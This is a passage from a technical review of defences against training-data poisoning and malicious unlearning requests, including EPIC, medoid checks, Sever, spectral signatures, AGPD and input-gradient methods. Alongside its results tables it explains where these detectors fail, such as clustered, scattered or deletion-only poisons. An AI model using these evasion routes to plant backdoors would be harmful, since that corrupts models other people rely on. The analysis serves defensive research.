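With 10% medoids, EPIC nearly matched the accuracy of spectral signatures, with less than a quarter of the attack success and about half the training time. Raising the share of medoids from 10% to 30% prevented one to two more attacks per hundred but caused 545 more errors on 10,000 ordinary test images. Training also got faster, but only because EPIC had discarded more data.

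A larger medoid share did help EPIC against a stronger attack. When the attacker could change pixels by up to 16/255, the gradient matching attack succeeded on 90% of 20 datasets in a 40-epoch run. EPIC reduced this to 10% with a medoid share of 10%, and to zero with a share of 20%. Accuracy fell from 92.01% without a defence to 91.15% with the smaller share and 89.07% with the larger.

Other defences also stopped most attacks, but they were less accurate or slower. Differentially private training, which limits each sample's influence and masks it with noise, held the success rate of gradient matching attacks to 2% over 200 epochs, but accuracy fell to 80.71%. Adversarial poisoning trains the model on poisons that the provider creates itself. In 40-epoch runs, 1% of attacks succeeded against one version of it, which reached 90.67% accuracy, compared with 2.7% and 90.92% for EPIC with 10%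 medoids. That version took just over two hours, while EPIC took 22 minutes.

Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with dropping the samples with the highest loss and with dropping those the model was least confident about. Both alternatives removed more clean images than EPIC and still left effective poisons in the data. At different points in training, an effective poison could lie among its own class, among the target's class or on the boundary, and its loss was often not unusually high. Difficult clean images can have a higher loss, but they tend to have similar images nearby. For example, a large class usually contains several photographs of cat-like dogs, which protects them from EPIC but not from a cut-off on loss.

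Yang and colleagues acknowledge that effective poisons would escape EPIC if they formed a cluster. They expect such an attack to require a lot of resources to prepare and possibly be less effective, but they didn't test one. Their threat model includes an attacker who knows the defence. However, the poisons in their experiments came from attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so the low success rates apply to attackers who don't adapt to EPIC.

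### Tests since 2024

Every later paper that compares itself with EPIC proposes a rival defence, so the researchers had little reason to tune EPIC carefully. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) keeps every sample but slightly alters each training image with a generative model to remove hidden changes. It treats EPIC as one of the two best earlier defences and reports better results than existing defences in every scenario tested. It also reports that ordinary JPEG compression often beat the leading earlier defences.

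Pooladzandi and colleagues, largely the same team, object that EPIC makes models less accurate on new data and takes too much computation for ordinary training. The accuracy losses when training from scratch support the first objection. The second is hard to reconcile with the training times above, where EPIC added 10 to 32 minutes to a 78-minute run.

De Gaspari and colleagues tested EPIC in transfer learning with a small dataset. They pretrained a network on most of CIFAR-10, then trained the last layer on 50 other images per class, with poisons making up 14% of the dataset. EPIC stopped every attack, but test accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% with a medoid share of 10% or 20%. At 30%, it fell to between 16% and 33%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, which left a model of little use to the provider or an attacker.

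According to De Gaspari and colleagues, Yang and colleagues saw no such loss because the provider in their experiments trained the last layer on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which the pretrained network had already seen. That is unusual, because people mostly use transfer learning when they have little data of their own. Class size probably also contributes. If EPIC removes one innocent image per class after every epoch, a class of 5,000 loses 1% of its images in 50 epochs, while a class of 50 loses all of them. The runaway removal described above would also do more damage with a 30% share than with smaller ones. This fits the sudden drop, though De Gaspari and colleagues didn't investigate its cause.

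The most detailed re-test is in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which counted the poisons that EPIC removed. The table gives averages over 20 poisoned datasets per attack, with changes of up to 8/255. The last column gives the number of poisons that random removal of the same number of images would catch.

| Attack and setting | Attack success without and with EPIC | Images removed | Poisons caught | Expected at random |
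|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision, transfer learning | 15% → 0% | 9,192 of 50,000 | 388 of 500 | 92 |
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | 100% → 10% | 9,243 of 50,000 | 448 of 500 | 92 |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 75% → 10% | 19,405 of 50,000 | 58 of 500 | 194 |
| Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | 30% → 30% | 40,036 of 100,000 | 87 of 250 | 100 |

In transfer learning, EPIC caught most of the poisons, about four to five times as many as random removal would, but around 95% of the images it removed were clean. When models were trained from scratch, it discarded almost 40% of CIFAR-10 and caught fewer poisons than random removal, so it would have misled anyone using it to identify poisoned samples.

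Yet the gradient-matching attack mostly failed, possibly because only a few of the poisons were effective. If only about 40 of the 500 matter, the 58 that EPIC caught could include nearly all of them, while the harmless majority stayed in large groups, as Yang and colleagues predicted. However, Han and colleagues didn't check which poisons were effective, and another result from the same experiment weakens this explanation. Deep k-NN, a filter that compares each image's label with those of its neighbours, also lowered the attack's success from 75% to 10%, although it removed only 205 images, 19 of them poisons. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%, far too much for a loss of 0.4% of the data. The models trained after filtering may therefore have been trained differently from the undefended ones, which could have weakened the attack regardless of which images the filter removed.

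On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, EPIC did not lower the attack's success rate, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7%. Yang and colleagues had reported that EPIC cut the same attack's success rate from 40% to zero, also when training from scratch, with accuracy falling from 61.8% to 57.5%. With EPIC, the attack succeeded on none of Yang and colleagues' ten poisoned datasets and on six of Han and colleagues' 20. If the true success rate were the same in both studies, all six successes would fall among Han and colleagues' 20 datasets about 7% of the time.

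## Applying the check to unlearning requests

In 2023, Qian and colleagues applied a rule from ordinary training, flagging isolated medoids, to unlearning requests. A provider handling a request is better placed than one screening a new dataset because it already has a trained model, knows which samples have just changed, and can keep a copy of the parameters from before the request.

### The attack and the check

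The attacker poses as someone whose data the provider used and asks the provider to correct many training images at once. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and crafts the corrections so that the updated model misclassifies one test image, for example by labeling a bird as a dog. Qian and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and updated with the first-order formula. Corrections to 6% of the training images succeeded in about 76% of attempts, while random noise had almost no effect. Attackers who could not see the model prepared the corrections on a different network. When they corrected 8% of the images, they succeeded in 43% to 93% of attempts, depending on the pair of networks.

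To defend against this, the provider carries out the whole request, finds the medoids of each class at $\theta_u$ by bandit search, and unlearns the isolated ones with an existing unlearning method.

The survey by Liu and colleagues contrasts this approach with defences that may deny a request when a measured discrepancy exceeds a threshold. Here, a person whose replacement is flagged still has the original removed from the model. But the check covers the whole class, so the last step can also remove samples from people who made no request. A provider could unlearn only the flagged samples that belong to the request. If an honest request covers a tenth of the data and false alarms are spread evenly, this would avoid about nine in ten of them. But it would also leave in place any poison an attacker had planted earlier.

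### Results on three datasets

For SISA, Qian and colleagues divided 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images into five shards, three of which the attacker targeted. They made 40% of the samples medoids.

The tests on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, used a small two-layer network and a medoid share of 20%. They covered two approximate methods, the first-order update and unrolling SGD, which adds back gradients computed at the model's initial parameters. A further test used the first 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a larger network and pixel changes of up to 16/255.

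| Unlearning method and data | Share of samples in the request | Attack success without and with the check | Test accuracy without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, CIFAR-10 | 4% | 52.5% → 0% | 62.89% → 74.17% |
| SISA, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.5% → 2.5% | 61.19% → 71.09% |
| First-order, Dogfish | 4% | 65.0% → 0% | 88.60% → 82.73% |
| First-order, Dogfish | 8% | 97.5% → 0% | 77.16% → 81.52% |
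| First-order, Dogfish | 10% | 100% → 0% | 79.09% → 80.50% |
| Unrolling SGD, Dogfish | 4% | 62.5% → 0% | 88.69% → 83.25% |
| Unrolling SGD, Dogfish | 10% | 100% → 0% | 74.91% → 82.62% |
| First-order, Tiny ImageNet | 4% | 53.85% → 0% | not reported |
| First-order, Tiny ImageNet | 8% | 62.5% → 2.5% | not reported |

After the check, no more than 5% of attacks succeeded in any test. This is a large effect, but the numbers are less precise than they look. The margins of error that Qian and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 and Dogfish match 40 attempts per entry. Even if none of 40 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%, and these attempts may not be independent because they used only five sets of target images. On Tiny ImageNet, the margins match 26 to 32 attempts without the check and 40 with it, so the two sets of attempts can't have been identical.

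Qian and colleagues say that the defence retains test accuracy and even improves it slightly. On Dogfish, this is true only of the larger requests. At a request size of 4%, the first-order model lost 5.87 points, or about 35 additional errors on 600 test images, and unrolling SGD lost 5.44 points. The losses at 6% were just as large. Accuracy rose at 8% and 10% because the attack had already damaged the model. With the check, accuracy was between 80% and 84% for every request size, which suggests that the procedure itself lowers accuracy and that the damage from larger attacks hides this effect.

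Running the check after an honest request would measure that drawback. Qian and colleagues didn't do this, although honest requests are probably most of what a provider receives. The drop to about 77% at 8% is also a warning sign, and a provider would see it without computing any gradients.

Qian and colleagues also report no defence results for some of the attacks in their paper, including those that use corrections prepared on a different network, those that aim at any wrong label, and those on two of the unlearning methods. On Dogfish, the attacker changes the 2,048 numbers that represent each image rather than the image itself, which gives more control than someone who can only upload photographs has.

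### What stopped the attacks

Qian and colleagues don't report how many samples the check flagged, or how many of those were malicious. A falling success rate therefore doesn't show that the check found the harmful samples.

Assigning samples to medoids at random gives a rough estimate of how many medoids would be isolated by chance. Each CIFAR-10 shard holds 4,000 images, about 400 per class, so a 40% share means 160 medoids per class. Around 36 of these would be isolated even if nothing were wrong, or 9% of the shard across all classes. On Dogfish, with about 900 images per class and a 20% share, the same estimate gives only three per class. Unlearning six or seven ordinary samples out of 1,800 shouldn't cause 35 more errors. Either the check flagged many more samples than that, or the second round of unlearning itself harmed the model.

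The second round could also have stopped the attack by itself. Qian and colleagues show that in one shard the attack's loss settled near zero, the value at which the model scores the wrong class and its strongest rival equally. A target that close to the boundary might return to its correct class after almost any change to the model. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen samples and measuring how often the attack still succeeds would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

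The SISA results raise a similar doubt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with the check, and the paper doesn't explain why. Removing harmful images from three shards is unlikely to raise accuracy that much, since the attack targeted single test images. The screened models may have been trained or evaluated differently from the others, and a difference in training could also have weakened the attack.

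The only theorem Qian and colleagues give is about the attack. It bounds how far a malicious request can shift the gradient under second-order unlearning, and the bound grows with the square of the number of altered samples and of the size of the changes. The theorem doesn't cover the medoids or the second round of unlearning, although Qian and colleagues write that their defence gives robustness guarantees, so that a provider need not worry about attackers with clever algorithms. The attacks in the experiments also didn't try to evade the check, even though groups of similar replacements are a known weakness of any rule that looks for isolated points.

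Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) ran tests of this kind on a related defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. Their defence looks for poisoned examples in the training data of models that summarize text. It flags examples with an unusually strong influence on the model, checks them for signs such as a toxic summary, and unlearns them by gradient ascent. Under four kinds of attack designed around the defence, including poisons with only moderate influence and poisons spread over several batches, the share of normal behaviour it restored fell from 85.3% to between 78% and 82%. This small loss is weak evidence about medoids, because strong influence and isolation are different signals.

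### One update instead of many epochs

The argument that harmful samples end up isolated comes from EPIC, where the model trains on them for many epochs. Conditions in SISA are similar, because the provider retrains the affected shards for 200 epochs on data that include the replacements. But EPIC starts its checks early in training, and by the end most gradients are small and harder to tell apart. Qian and colleagues describe their search as iterative but don't say at which epochs it runs.

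First-order unlearning is a single step. To a first approximation, the gradient of a replacement $\tilde z$ after that step is

$$g(\tilde z; \theta_u) \approx g(\tilde z; \theta^*) + H_{\tilde z}\,(\theta_u - \theta^*),$$

where $H_{\tilde z}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that sample's loss. If the step is small, the second term is small as well, and a replacement that did not stand out before the update will hardly stand out after it. The provider could then check the replacements at $\theta^*$ before carrying out the request, which would save the second round. On Dogfish the steps can't all have been small, given how much accuracy some of them cost.

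The condition that the replacements must imitate the target's gradient also comes from ordinary training, and it doesn't quite fit a modification request. Let $t$ be the target with the wrong label. The first-order update changes its loss to about

$$\ell(t, \theta_u) \approx \ell(t, \theta^*) - \tau\, g(t) \cdot \sum_{p} \big( g(\tilde z_p) - g(z_p) \big).$$

So the attacker needs the differences between the new and old gradients to point toward $g(t)$, but the new gradients themselves don't have to. When the model fitted the originals well, the old gradients are close to zero, so the differences are nearly equal to the new gradients. Otherwise the two can differ a lot.

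Suppose a user replaces a noisy photograph of a cat, which the model rates as 0.30 dog, 0.60 cat and 0.10 bird, with a clean one that it rates as 0.05 dog, 0.90 cat and 0.05 bird. The clean photograph's gradient is (0.05, −0.10, 0.05), close to those of other cats the model classifies easily. Subtracting the old gradient from it gives (−0.25, 0.30, −0.05), which is about three times as long and raises the score for dog. This request is honest, but if a malicious request caused the same shift, a check on the replacement alone would miss it.

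A provider that has kept the originals could compute these differences and look for outliers. It could also add them up to see which direction the whole request pushes the model. Qian and colleagues did not test either approach.

### Requests that only delete

Qian and colleagues say that their attack extends easily to requests for deleting whole samples, but they tested only modifications. Their defence is harder to extend because, once the provider has carried out a removal request, the deleted samples are no longer among the data it clusters. A check at that point can find only samples that remain, such as planted images in the retain set.

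To screen the deleted samples themselves, the provider would have to run the check before the update. It would compute gradients at $\theta^*$ for the whole class, with the forget set still in it, choose medoids, and check which isolated medoids the request names. This takes little computation for an image classifier, but the result would be hard to interpret because removing a sample adds its gradient, whereas training subtracts it. An attacker who wants a bird classified as a dog therefore needs to delete samples whose gradients point away from the gradient of that bird labelled "dog".

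Photograph C from the earlier example, a probable bird labelled "dog", has the gradient (−0.90, 0.05, 0.85). An honest photograph of a bird that the model rates as 0.20 dog, 0.10 cat and 0.70 bird has the gradient (0.20, 0.10, −0.30). The dot product of the two is −0.43, so unlearning the honest bird lowers the loss on C and moves the model toward classifying C as a dog. The most useful deletions for this attacker are ordinary birds that resemble the target. These photographs are similar to many others in their class, so the isolation rule gives no reason to flag them.

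Qian and colleagues did not test a gradient check before a removal, and published tests of one are hard to find. If the check flags a replacement, the provider can remove the suspicious sample and still honour the request. If it flags a deletion, the provider would have to choose between refusing the request and carrying out the removal the attacker wants.

Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, propose a way around this, called healing, that needs no detection. The provider holds back some samples from training. When a request deletes a training sample, the provider trains the model on the most similar held-back sample, if it is similar enough. This means withholding data that the model could have learned from at the start. They also acknowledge a paradox, since training on a very similar sample brings back some of what the request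 was meant to remove.

### Requests in federated learning

Per-sample screening depends on the provider holding the samples, which it doesn't in federated learning. Clients, such as several banks building a shared credit model, train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied a malicious client that uses unlearning requests to change the shared model's prediction for another client's customer. When every client had similar data, an attack with two malicious clients and 0.3% malicious requests succeeded in an average of 91% of cases on shopping records, 84% on handwritten digits and 93% on CIFAR-10. Overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

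The server can still compare clients, even though it can't compare samples with the rest of their class. Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious clients sent larger updates than the others in the early rounds. Their defence multiplies unusually large updates by a small factor $\lambda$ before adding them to the shared model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it worked better than the two existing defences they tried, adversarial training and an anomaly detector, but the attack still succeeded on average 35% of the time on shopping records, 15% on digits and 58% on CIFAR-10.

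The rule for "unusually large" uses the interquartile range, the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. Suppose eight clients send updates of length 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 3.0. The quartiles are 1.1 and 1.35. The usual rule flags anything more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. The threshold here is 1.73, so the rule flags only the client at 3.0. Chen and colleagues write that updates above the upper quartile can count as malicious. Taken literally, that also flags the client at 1.4 and, in general, about a quarter of all clients in every round. Both versions become less effective as the number of attackers grows, because once more than a quarter of the clients send large updates, the upper quartile falls among those updates.

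Unlike a rule based on length alone, the isolation rule might catch a sample whose gradient has an ordinary length but an odd direction. Chen and colleagues make no direct comparison. They cite the 2023 paper for its attack but state that there were no defences against malicious unlearning. Each client could run the 2023 check on its own data, but a malicious client has no reason to run it honestly.

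### Whether unlearning the flagged samples repairs the model

Unlearning a flagged sample can leave part of its effect in the model, as scaling down an update does. In the first-order case, the request moves the parameters by $-\tau\, g(\tilde z; \theta^*)$ for each replacement. Unlearning that replacement afterwards moves them by $+\tau\, g(\tilde z; \theta_u)$. If the model has partly fitted the replacement in between, the later gradient is shorter. If the gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to a third of its length, unlearning reverses only a third of the shift.

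A provider that has kept $\theta^*$ can avoid this. It can discard $\theta_u$ and apply the request again without the flagged replacements:

$$\theta = \theta^* + \tau \sum_{z \in Z} g(z; \theta^*) - \tau \sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z \setminus F} g(\tilde z; \theta^*),$$

where $F$ is the set of flagged replacements. Their contribution then disappears completely, and the provider can delete its copy of $\theta^*$ once the request is finished. SISA is just as clean, because the provider retrains the affected shards without the flagged samples.

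Poison learned during the original training is a harder case, because there is no earlier clean model to go back to. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tests eight approximate unlearning methods on this case, but not SISA or the update rules that Qian and colleagues used. The models were GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews, and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In most experiments, the researchers poisoned 1.5% of the training data. They gave each method the complete list of poisons and up to a tenth of the original training compute. None of the methods matched a model retrained without the poisons across the different attacks.

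Gradient ascent, the method most similar to the first-order update for removals, reduced the effect of targeted poisons on ResNet-18 but brought no similar improvement on GPT-2. When image classifiers had been poisoned to lower their overall accuracy, gradient ascent reduced it further, from 70–82% to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. One is that poisons shift the parameters much further than the same number of random clean samples would, so a short round of unlearning can't bring the parameters back. The other is that the shift is almost perpendicular to the gradients of the clean data, so further training on clean data hardly reverses it. According to the researchers, a method has to use the poisons' own gradients. The defence of Qian and colleagues can do this for the samples it flags, but any poisons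 it misses keep their effect. The experiment used a complete list of the poisons, which a real screen won't provide.

A failed repair is also easy to overlook. By a standard membership test, most of the eight methods seemed to have worked. The researchers found what was left with a more sensitive test. They had added random noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to some training images and kept a record of it. For each of these images they computed

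$$I = \frac{g_x \cdot \xi}{\varepsilon\, \lVert g_x \rVert},$$

where $g_x$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the image without noise. If the model carries no trace of the noise, $I$ averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. After unlearning, the average was still too high. A provider could add noise to a few images of its own and use them to test its unlearning method before relying on it.

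More recent results with gradient ascent are better. Thota and Nilizadeh report that it restored most of the normal behaviour of their summarization models, using a quarter to a sixth of the computing resources needed for full retraining. They measured what the models wrote, such as whether summaries had become toxic, whereas the 2024 experiments also tested for hidden traces of the poison. A model can behave normally again and still carry some influence from the poison, so normal behaviour doesn't show that it has unlearned the data. Normal behaviour may still be enough for a provider that only wants to stop an attack.

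Full retraining without the flagged samples removes their influence entirely but takes much more compute. It doesn't help with harmful samples that the check missed, because the new model trains on those again. A provider that finds several flags in one modification request can therefore leave out all of that request's replacement samples when it retrains. The requester's original samples are removed either way, and nobody else loses data.

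The loss of accuracy is probably small. When Jasiorski and colleagues removed up to 30% of the training data at random from three image datasets and retrained, accuracy hardly changed. However, two of their three networks had been pretrained on other data, and an attacker's samples are not a random selection, so a provider should still measure accuracy on each class before releasing the new model.

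## Other outlier scores in gradient space

The isolated-medoid rule flags samples without close neighbours, so it can miss a group of poisoned samples with similar gradients. Researchers have also scored samples by their position along a shared direction, by the length of their gradients, and by whether they belong to a small group within their class. All the results below come from experiments on training data, none of which used a forget set or the replacements in a modification request.

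### Spectral scores

A few samples can change a model's parameters substantially only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) bases its filter on this idea.

1. The provider trains the model on all the data.
2. It computes every sample's gradient $g_i$ at the trained parameters and subtracts the average gradient $\bar g$.
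3. It finds the direction $v$ along which these centred gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix with one centred gradient per row.
4. It gives each sample the outlier score
$$\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar g) \cdot v\big)^2.$$
5. It removes some of the samples with the highest scores, retrains, and repeats until the scores are low enough.

The six gradients from the k-medoids example have the average $(3.5, 2)$, and $v$ is about $(0.96, 0.29)$.

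| Sample | Gradient | Score | Score after removing f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 15.4 | 10.6 |
| b | (1, 0) | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| c | (0, 1) | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| d | (5, 5) | 5.3 | 14.5 |
| e | (5, 6) | 6.7 | 20.7 |
| f | (10, 0) | 32.0 | |

The outlier $f$ has by far the highest score. Although $d$ and $e$ lie well away from the main group, they have the two lowest scores, because $f$ largely determines the direction and pulls the average towards them. After $f$ is removed, $e$ and $d$ score highest. Repeating the procedure can therefore find a pair that the isolated-medoid rule misses with three medoids.

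Sever chooses its cut-off at random between zero and the highest score. In the example, this always removes $f$, but it also removes the ordinary sample $a$ 48% of the time. The theoretical guarantee depends on this randomness.

Suppose an attacker controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, and the honest gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. With at least 90% probability, Sever then finds parameters where the gradient of the true average loss has norm at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus the error of ordinary training. This bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters, but it covers only the average loss, which hardly changes when an attacker makes the model misclassify one particular photograph.

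With 1% of a spam dataset corrupted, a model trained with Sever misclassified 7.4% of test emails, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives and 3% without corruption. In a linear regression that predicted how drugs affect protein activity, with 10% of the data corrupted, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without corruption.

Scattered poisons are difficult to detect with a spectral score. Forty identical gradients of length $r$ add $40r^2$ to the sum of squared projections along their direction, but forty mutually perpendicular gradients of the same length add at most $r^2$ along any direction, which is the most a single gradient can add. This fits the comparison by Yang and colleagues, who described effective poisons as scattered and found that the spectral filter stopped fewer attacks than EPIC.

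A small shift shared by many samples is also hard to detect. Suppose the clean gradients of a class have standard deviation $\sigma$ along some direction. Shifting 1% of the samples by $10\sigma$ moves the class average by $0.1\sigma$ and nearly doubles the variance. Shifting 10% of them by $\sigma$ moves the average equally far but raises the variance by only 9%. If those samples all arrived in one request, a test of the request's average gradient would still detect them.

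### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied the same score to activations, the values a layer of the network produces for an input. For each class, their filter removes 1.5 times as many samples as the provider thinks an attacker could have poisoned. The provider then retrains the model from scratch.

They also proved when the score works. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average activations of the honest and poisoned samples in a class, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The score separates the groups if

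$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The averages of the honest and poisoned samples must be about $11\sigma$ apart with 5% poison and about $24\sigma$ apart with 1%. "Separates" means that some threshold has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the honest samples above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples below it. So even when the condition holds, nearly half of the samples above the threshold could be honest.

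The attacks in the experiments added a small mark to CIFAR-10 images and changed the labels, for example from airplane to bird. With 250 such images, 5% of a class, models misclassified around 90% of marked test images. The filter often found all of the poisoned images. After retraining, the misclassification rate on marked images was within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues couldn't detect the poisoned images using pixels instead of activations, and the lengths of the activation vectors overlapped too much to separate poisoned images from clean ones. They also tried robust optimization techniques designed against attacks on overall accuracy, but these didn't reliably find the poisoned images. The techniques that use loss gradients probably failed because the model had learned the backdoor, so it fit the poisoned images well and their gradients were short.

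A poisoned image is harder to find when its activations resemble those of the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of a filter on a class with 100 poisoned images. The researchers specified which class to search and set the filter to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, and for one pair it found almost half.

The scores also depend on the share of poisoned samples. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned and honest samples form two equally tight groups a distance $D$ apart. The class average lies between the groups, so a poisoned sample scores $(1-\alpha)^2 D^2$ and an honest one $\alpha^2 D^2$. At 10% poison, poisoned samples score 81 times as high as honest ones. At 50% the scores are equal, and above that the honest samples score higher and look like the outliers.

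### Outlier gradients and influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how removing a training sample $z_j$ would change the loss on a validation set $V$:

$$\Delta(z_j) = \Big(\sum_{z \in V} g(z)\Big)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\, g(z_j).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian summed over the training samples. If $\Delta$ is negative, removing the sample would lower the validation loss, so the sample is harmful. For a large network, $H^{-1}$ is the difficult part to compute.

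Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, noticed that everything before $g(z_j)$ is the same for all training samples. They also reasoned that most samples help a trained model and only a minority harm it. Their hypothesis is that the harmful minority are outliers in gradient space, where an ordinary outlier detector can find them without the Hessian. (They print the influence formula with an extra minus sign, which would swap helpful and harmful samples, but their own method doesn't use the formula.)

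The hypothesis doesn't follow from the formula. The sign of $\Delta$ divides gradient space along a flat boundary, with harmful samples on one side. An outlier detector measures how unusual a sample is regardless of its side, so it can flag a helpful sample with a long gradient and miss a harmful one close to the boundary.

Chhabra and colleagues tried three detectors. Two use only the length of the gradient. One measures it as the sum of the absolute entries (L1), and the other uses Euclidean length (L2). The third is an isolation forest, which repeatedly picks a random coordinate and cuts the data at a random value. It treats samples that end up alone after few cuts as outliers. With the six gradients, the first cut isolates $f$ with probability 25% and $e$ with probability about 8%, and it can't isolate any of the others.

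In a small test with 250 artificial points, 20 of them mislabelled, the isolation forest correctly classified 96% of the points as mislabelled or not, and the length scores correctly classified 98%. Flagging nothing would have scored 92%. Removing the points flagged by the isolation forest raised the model's test accuracy from 90% to 96%, but removing those flagged by the length scores lowered it to 87%, even though the length scores had classified more points correctly.

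The larger tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labelling mistakes made by real annotators. Chhabra and colleagues removed the 5% of images with the most unusual gradients and retrained the model.

| Data and share of wrong labels | No removal | L1 length | L2 length | Isolation forest | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 9% | 90.87% | 91.86% | 92.21% | 91.36% | 92.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 17% | 89.17% | 90.66% | 90.25% | 90.20% | 90.09% |
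| CIFAR-10, 40% | 82.27% | 84.20% | 82.99% | 83.72% | 83.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.36% | 60.32% | 61.40% | 60.99% | 60.94% |

In every row, one of the three scores was best, but never by more than 0.6 points. Which one varied by row, so a provider wouldn't know in advance which to use. In the row with 40% wrong labels, removing 5% of the images could eliminate at most an eighth of the mislabeled images.

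These mistakes were accidental. A mislabeled sample usually has a high loss and a long gradient, whereas the planted images in many backdoor attacks have correct labels and short gradients. Scores based on gradient length should do worse on these images, although the paper's main experiments didn't include backdoors.

### The spread of gradient directions within a class

A planted image that the model fits well has a small loss gradient, whichever layer the provider uses. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, avoid this problem by differentiating the output score of the sample's label instead of the loss. Their method, AGPD, takes the gradient of this score with respect to a layer's activations, averages it over the positions in the image, and compares samples only by the direction of the result.

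The idea is that a model uses different features to give clean and poisoned images the same label. It classifies an ordinary frog as "frog" by its shape and colour, and a poisoned ship as "frog" by the trigger. The two images' activations may be close together even though their gradients point in different directions.

AGPD needs at least one sample per class that the provider knows to be clean. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between the gradient of sample $i$ and that of the clean reference. The method finds the sample with the largest angle and measures every sample's angle $\varphi_i$ to that one as well. The spread of the class is

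$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\cos\theta_i - \cos\varphi_i)^2}.$$

A class is suspicious if its $\rho$ is far above the median of all classes. The method examines every layer and uses the one where a class stands out most. Within a suspicious class it computes

$$s_i = \frac{1 - \cos\varphi_i}{(1 - \cos\varphi_i) + (1 - \cos\theta_i)},$$

which is 0 for a gradient that points the same way as the farthest one and 1 for one that points the same way as the reference. It removes samples with $s_i$ below 0.05, finds the farthest of the remaining samples, and repeats. If the farthest gradient is at right angles to the reference, a round removes the gradients between the two that lie within about 16 degrees of the farthest. The program continues until the class is empty, then goes back to a round where the distribution of $s_i$ had settled.

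One sample can determine the spread. If a single gradient is perpendicular to an otherwise uniform class, each of the other gradients has a cosine of about 0 with it and about 1 with the rest, so $\rho$ is about 1. This makes the measure sensitive to small attacks, but one unusual, harmless photograph could raise $\rho$ just as much.

Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD and eight other detectors against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, most of which poisoned 10% of the training images. On average, AGPD caught 96.7% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.17% of the clean ones, about 77 of 45,000. On Tiny ImageNet it caught 99.9%. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, it caught around 90%. AGPD had ten clean samples per class in these tests, but with only one it still caught more than 90% in many of the attacks.

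Spectral signatures caught only 10.7% of the poisoned images on average, though the conditions were unfavourable. In most of the attacks, all 5,000 poisoned images had the same label, so they made up about half of that class, and at that proportion poisoned and clean images can have equal spectral scores. The reported rates fit this, since the filter removed about 1,400 poisoned images and some 20 clean ones against one attack, but two poisoned images and about 1,400 clean ones against another. Even against the first attack, it removed too few images in total to catch more than 30% of the poisoned ones.

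### Gradients at the pixels

*Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) uses the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows which parts of an image the model is sensitive to. In a backdoored model, these should include the trigger.

Input gradients are too noisy for a person to see the trigger in a single one, so Chan and Ong combine all the images with the same label. They model each centred input gradient as $h = \beta\mu + \text{noise}$, where $\mu$ is the trigger's contribution and $\beta$ is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones. If the noise has variance $\eta$ in every direction and a share $\varepsilon$ of the images is poisoned, the average of $hh^\top$ is

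$$\varepsilon\, \mu\mu^\top + \eta I.$$

Its top eigenvector points along $\mu$, so the method can recover the trigger's direction without labels marking which images contain the trigger. In the paper's examples, the recovered vector looked like the real trigger.

The method then projects every input gradient onto this vector and fits a Gaussian mixture of two bell curves to the projections. The projections of clean images should form a curve centred at zero, while those of poisoned images should form one centred elsewhere. In a class without poison, the two fitted curves nearly coincide. In all 18 experiments, the class whose curves were farthest apart was the attacker's target class.

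The separation is clearest when the loss is computed with the poisoned images' original class as the label. Chan and Ong explain that the trigger then keeps the model from predicting that label, so the gradient concentrates on the trigger. Using a label the model doesn't predict probably also keeps the gradient from vanishing. The method finds the original class by trying each label and taking the one that produces the largest projections.

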